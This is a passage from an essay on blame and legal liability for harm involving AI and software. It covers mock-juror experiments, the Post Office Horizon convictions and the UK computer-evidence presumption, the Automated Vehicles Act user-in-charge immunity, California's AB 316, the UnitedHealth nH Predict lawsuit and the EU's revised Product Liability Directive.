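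In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, and participants still rated each party separately. The user's average blame was 28, compared with 50 in the version with a single AI. The two versions had different groups of participants, and the later group was older on average, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

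### Taking the AI off the verdict form

A court can't order an AI to pay damages, so American juries have to divide fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors reassign the blame they would otherwise give to an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

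About 36 percent of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. They blamed it much more often when the deploying company had also helped cause the harm. Participants assigned the AI some fault in about 40 percent of answers about the leaked manuscript, but in fewer than 10 percent of those about the weight-loss plan.

Three participants began with identical answers on the manuscript case, assigning 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then dealt with the AI's 15 percent in different ways.

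| Second answer | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| All three take shares in proportion to their original fault | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and user take more than their proportion | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. If the company should have taken all of the AI's fault, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent). If it is acceptable to divide that fault among the remaining parties in proportion to their original shares, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27 percent), after excluding two that gave the AI all the fault, for which the calculation is impossible. The first figure depends on a view about what the law should do, so the second is better evidence that removing the AI changed how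 participants compared the remaining parties.

Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. People often change their answers slightly when asked again, and some of those changes would have counted as leakage.

When fault shifts to the victim, the victim receives less money. If the victim's loss were $100,000 and the court simply deducted the victim's share of fault, raising that share from 10 to 25 percent, as the third participant did, would reduce the payment from $90,000 to $75,000. Shifting fault to the user may also reduce what the victim receives if the user can't pay.

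In the last stage, some participants learned a legal rule with a sharp cutoff, such as one that denies any payment to a victim at least 50 percent at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cutoff, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without one. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and repeated nearly the same explanation. Nguyen and colleagues note that real juries in some states with such a cutoff are less likely to find victims more than half at fault, though those states may differ in other ways.

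The mock jurors also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. In 84 percent of the comparisons, the party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as the other, compared with about 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled. This result may still be compatible with the finding by Beckers and colleagues that a driver's ability made no difference, because the mock jurors' ranking combined ability with duty and causation, and ability alone may have mattered much less.

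### Which results depend on the questions

In these experiments, whether people blame humans or machines more depends on who fails, who makes the choice and which parties the researchers include, so the results don't support a general rule either way.

| Study | Who could receive blame | How participants answered | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | A person, and the car or its maker | Separate ratings | The person, when both failed |
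| Franklin and colleagues | One driver | One rating | Machines |
| Avery | A driver, and the AI or the people behind it | One scale between the two | The driver |
| Beckers and colleagues | Driver, car and manufacturer | Separate ratings | The driver |
| Lima and colleagues | AI, developer and user | Separate ratings | The developer and user |
| Carro and Lagnado | User and AI, sometimes a developer | Separate ratings | Usually whoever chose the crime |
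| Nguyen and colleagues | Victim, company, user and AI | Shares of 100 percent | It varied by case |

The most consistent result is that people blame a driver more than the automation when the two share control and both fail. Three research groups found this using different stories and different kinds of rating, though the size of the difference was much less consistent. On Avery's single scale, participants could give blame to the AI only by taking it from the driver, which may partly explain why that result is so lopsided.

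People also readily blame developers when a question mentions them. A survey that asks only "Was it the driver or the AI?" could therefore miss much of the blame respondents would place on a company. The mock-juror study suggests that when the AI is left off a list, its share of the blame doesn't automatically shift to the company behind it.

None of these experiments measures how often real reports are wrong. The researchers told participants what each party had done, whereas early coverage of the crash in Spring, Texas, repeated a mistaken police statement that the driver's seat had been empty. A reader who believed that statement and blamed Autopilot was wrong about the facts but not necessarily biased against machines. To study such mistakes, researchers could give participants an early news report, then the investigators' findings, and see how many change their minds.

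A low blame rating for a machine is not necessarily a mistake either. Some people give an AI no blame because they think software cannot deserve any, though they may understand that it caused the harm. But in the stories by Awad and colleagues, people's ratings of cause followed the same pattern as their ratings of blame, so that belief can't fully explain the low blame ratings.

Researchers disagree about how these tendencies affect the news. Awad and colleagues connect their results to coverage of Joshua Brown's fatal Tesla crash in 2016, when an unsupported rumor spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter movie. Franklin and colleagues make the opposite prediction, that journalists who share their participants' views will write more articles blaming machines. Neither team measured a sample of news coverage. The *Benavides* verdict, which put most of the fault on the driver, resembles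 the results for shared control, but the jurors had heard detailed evidence about one car.

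## Laws that settle in advance who answers

The participants in those experiments knew what each party had done. A court often can't find this out but still has to decide who is guilty or who pays. Lawmakers deal with this partly through presumptions, which are facts a court accepts until somebody disproves them, and partly through rules that grant an immunity or take away a defense. With these rules, lawmakers decide in advance who will bear the risk of an unclear cause.

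### Horizon and the reliable computer

Subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract. Around 1999, the Post Office began to give them Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as a real loss, told the subpostmaster to repay it, and often prosecuted. Faults in Horizon had created some of these shortfalls.

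The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon software. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the number for the previous 11 years at 90, so convictions rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. This increase was a good reason to examine the software.

Until 2000, prosecutors had to do some of that examining. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti summarized these conditions in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the Law Gazette reports that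 the Post Office had also wanted it. After the repeal, criminal courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

A defendant can challenge the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to do so is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A subpostmaster could see the shortfall on the screen but not the fault that caused it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more data about Horizon's problems before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead without it, and she went to prison while pregnant.

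The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. Some came before the repeal took effect, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, so no court tested the evidence against them. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults, which was central to the Court of Appeal's decision to quash 39 convictions in 2021. The presumption made that failure more damaging, because a defendant who received no evidence of a fault had nothing to challenge the computer evidence with.

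In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions with a single statute. Ministers accepted that this might also clear some people who had stolen money, so 900 is the number of unsafe convictions, which may exceed the number of innocent people. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organization kept pretending that its data were always accurate. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

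### A slow reform

In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. The consultation closed in April 2025, and an opposition peer was still asking for the result eleven months later, according to Parallel Parliament.

Chakrabarti first proposed bringing back section 69. Her second version, in March 2026, would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, after the minister indicated a preference for changing the rules of criminal procedure instead. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, read from a letter in which the minister described stricter practice abroad, such as in Germany, where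 a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. He said the criminal courts in those countries had not "ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament).

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, was more worried. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. That is a fair objection to the old section 69, since almost every prosecution now involves phone records or camera footage, but a weaker one to Chakrabarti's second version, which required proof only after a reasonable challenge. The committee approved narrower draft rules on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The next rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the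 part on hearsay, and the presumption remained.

Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Subpostmasters whose cases involve Capture, a program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon, already have this difficulty. Lord Beamish told the Lords that there are fewer than 30 such cases. The Post Office first said it had no information about Capture, then opposed the first appeal (Parallel Parliament).

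### The user-in-charge

British lawmakers made a different choice for self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could control an authorized vehicle but is not controlling it while its automated driving feature is on. That person commits no offense through the way the vehicle drives, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorized vehicle must have a named organization, the authorized self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives.

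The immunity can also continue after the person takes over. It covers an offense that results from something the car did earlier, as long as the person's driving since taking over has met the standard of a careful and competent driver. Without this provision, a user who took over at the last second could be blamed for a dangerous situation the car had created.

The immunity has several exceptions. The car may issue a "transition demand", a request to take control within a set period, and a person who ignores it generally loses the immunity when the period ends. They keep it if the offense results from the car breaking certain requirements for what it does when nobody takes over. The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, a car the user has left badly parked, or someone who has tampered with the equipment to use the feature where it is not authorized. It does not cover being drunk either,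 because the Act does not count the driver's condition as part of how a vehicle is driven.

Someone who claims the immunity in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. If they rely on the car's failure to cope, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Nobody can use the immunity yet. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. The immunity will also be narrow. A vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" by itself to pass the Act's self-driving test (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*), so drivers using Level 2 systems, who have to watch the road, will remain responsible. Someone in Rafaela Vasquez's position, hired to supervise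 an unfinished system, would probably still face prosecution in Britain.

### California's AB 316

AB 316, a California statute in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in civil lawsuits that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. For example, a company whose software agent deletes a customer's records can't escape liability by saying that the agent made its own decision.

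AB 316 leaves most other defenses available. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly or wholly at fault. The person suing still has to prove a case under ordinary law, such as negligence or product liability.

AB 316 also does little to protect operators. A company that can't blame the machine can still blame the person who was supposed to be watching it, as Tesla did in the *Benavides* case, where the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver. Blaming the operator may often be correct, but AB 316 won't stop a jury from assigning too much fault to an operator who was poorly informed. It might even lead companies to blame operators more, because they can no longer blame the machine.

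### UnitedHealth and the human reviewer

The American insurer UnitedHealth has given that second kind of answer in a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Families of patients who had died sued in 2023. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) recounts their allegations that nH Predict denied care doctors had approved, and that the company knew the algorithm was wrong 90 percent of the time but counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing, saying that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

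The families' complaint bases the 90 percent figure on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, so the figure may not hold for all denials. Out of 10,000 denials, fewer than 100 patients would have appealed and about 90 would have won. The other 9,900 denials could have been mostly right or mostly wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though many of them may have been too sick to try.

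UnitedHealth's answer could be true and still leave out how much freedom the reviewers had. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's prediction. If so, a reviewer who often disagreed with the algorithm would have missed the target. To test the company's answer, a court would want to know how often reviewers departed from the prediction, how long they spent on each patient, and what happened to those who often disagreed. A high rate of agreement wouldn't settle the question, because it could mean either that the tool was very accurate or that reviewers had very little freedom to disagree.

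In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue, because UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Human review is now more important to the case, since UnitedHealth's defense is that people made the decisions, and the plaintiffs allege that it broke its promise that they would. AB 316 would add little even if the case were in California, because UnitedHealth does not claim that the AI acted alone.

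Killoran and Park argue that public anger at an algorithm can point investigators to what went wrong, even though it can't make the algorithm responsible. Complaints of being overruled or unable to intervene, which they call "diminished control", suggest that an institution has moved too much authority to a machine. These complaints can help investigators decide what to ask, but they don't establish what happened, because patients who say an algorithm overruled their doctor may be describing a decision that a person made.

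### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has focused on what an injured person can find out and prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own laws, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but the injured person ordinarily has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

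The injured person can get help with that proof. Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
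- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

A further rule applies when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The injured person then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Horizon's victims, by contrast, had to disprove a presumption with evidence that the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

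The directive covers deaths, injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data, but it would not have helped a subpostmaster fight a criminal charge. It also might not help UnitedHealth's patients if they were European, because they object mainly to an insurer's decision to stop paying.

### Two seconds' warning

Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 mph while its driver reads email, as the manufacturer allows. It fails to recognize a cyclist, sounds an alarm and hands over control when it is two seconds, or 88 feet, away from her. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to start braking, then braked hard at 0.7 g, would still hit her at about 21 mph.

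Suppose a car must give its driver 10 seconds' notice, the minimum in the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The car's log could show the alarm at the correct time or, because of a software fault, wrongly show it 12 seconds before the crash. The driver's position then depends heavily on which time the log shows.

| Rule | The log correctly shows 2 seconds | The log wrongly shows 12 seconds |
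|---|---|---|
| English computer presumption | The log supports the driver | The driver needs evidence that the log is wrong |
| User-in-charge immunity | It protects the driver, unless careless driving after taking over contributed | The driver seems to have ignored the demand and may lose it |
| AB 316 | The carmaker can't blame the car's autonomy and has a weak case against the driver | The carmaker can ask the jury to put most of the fault on the driver |
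| EU directive | The cyclist can use the log as evidence of a defect | The cyclist can seek other data that might expose the fault |

The second column shows how two British rules could combine to the driver's disadvantage. The driver has to prove that the transition period had not ended, and a criminal court would presume that the log showing it had ended is right. The driver might still avoid conviction, because a car that keeps going toward a cyclist after 10 seconds without a response may itself have broken the requirement to cope safely. The driver needs only some evidence of this before the prosecution has to disprove it.

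Under the EU directive, the carmaker can't reduce what it owes the cyclist by pointing to the driver's mistake, though it may be able to recover money from the driver afterward. In California, by contrast, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury believed the faulty log and wrongly assigned 80 percent of the fault to a driver with little insurance, the cyclist might never receive most of that money.

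### Paying without having done wrong

Critics object that rules fixed in advance can make people pay when they did nothing wrong. A carmaker whose software had worked might still lose under the EU directive because the case was too complex for anyone to explain. Supporters reply that without such rules, injured people lose many good claims for lack of evidence, and that the company can usually produce the records if they support its defense.

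Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 people sue over harm from software, and a defect caused the harm in 60 cases. Without access to the records, 15 of the 60 prove it and 45 wrongly lose. With disclosure and presumptions, 50 of the 60 win, but the company must also wrongly pay 8 of the 40 whose harm had another cause. The courts' mistakes fall from 45 to 18. Nobody can measure the real numbers until courts have applied the directive for some years.

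Who bears the mistakes matters as well as how many there are. A manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over its customers, while a subpostmaster could lose a business, a home and their freedom. This is a good reason to presume against the company in a claim for money and to be much more cautious in a criminal trial. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on algorithms in criminal justice, argues that the computer presumption undermines the presumption of innocence and that the burden of proof should move to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. It accepts that putting a burden of proof on defendants is sometimes lawful.

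Lawmakers can also get victims paid before anyone decides who is to blame. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt by an insured car that was driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Unlike most injured cyclists, the insurer can afford to hire experts and pursue a long dispute over the car's logs.

A payment or judgment under such rules is poor evidence of what caused the harm. If a company loses because it withheld its records, the court has presumed a defect that nobody has found. An analyst who counts the case as an AI failure may be making the Post Office's mistake in reverse, by treating a presumed defect as a fact.
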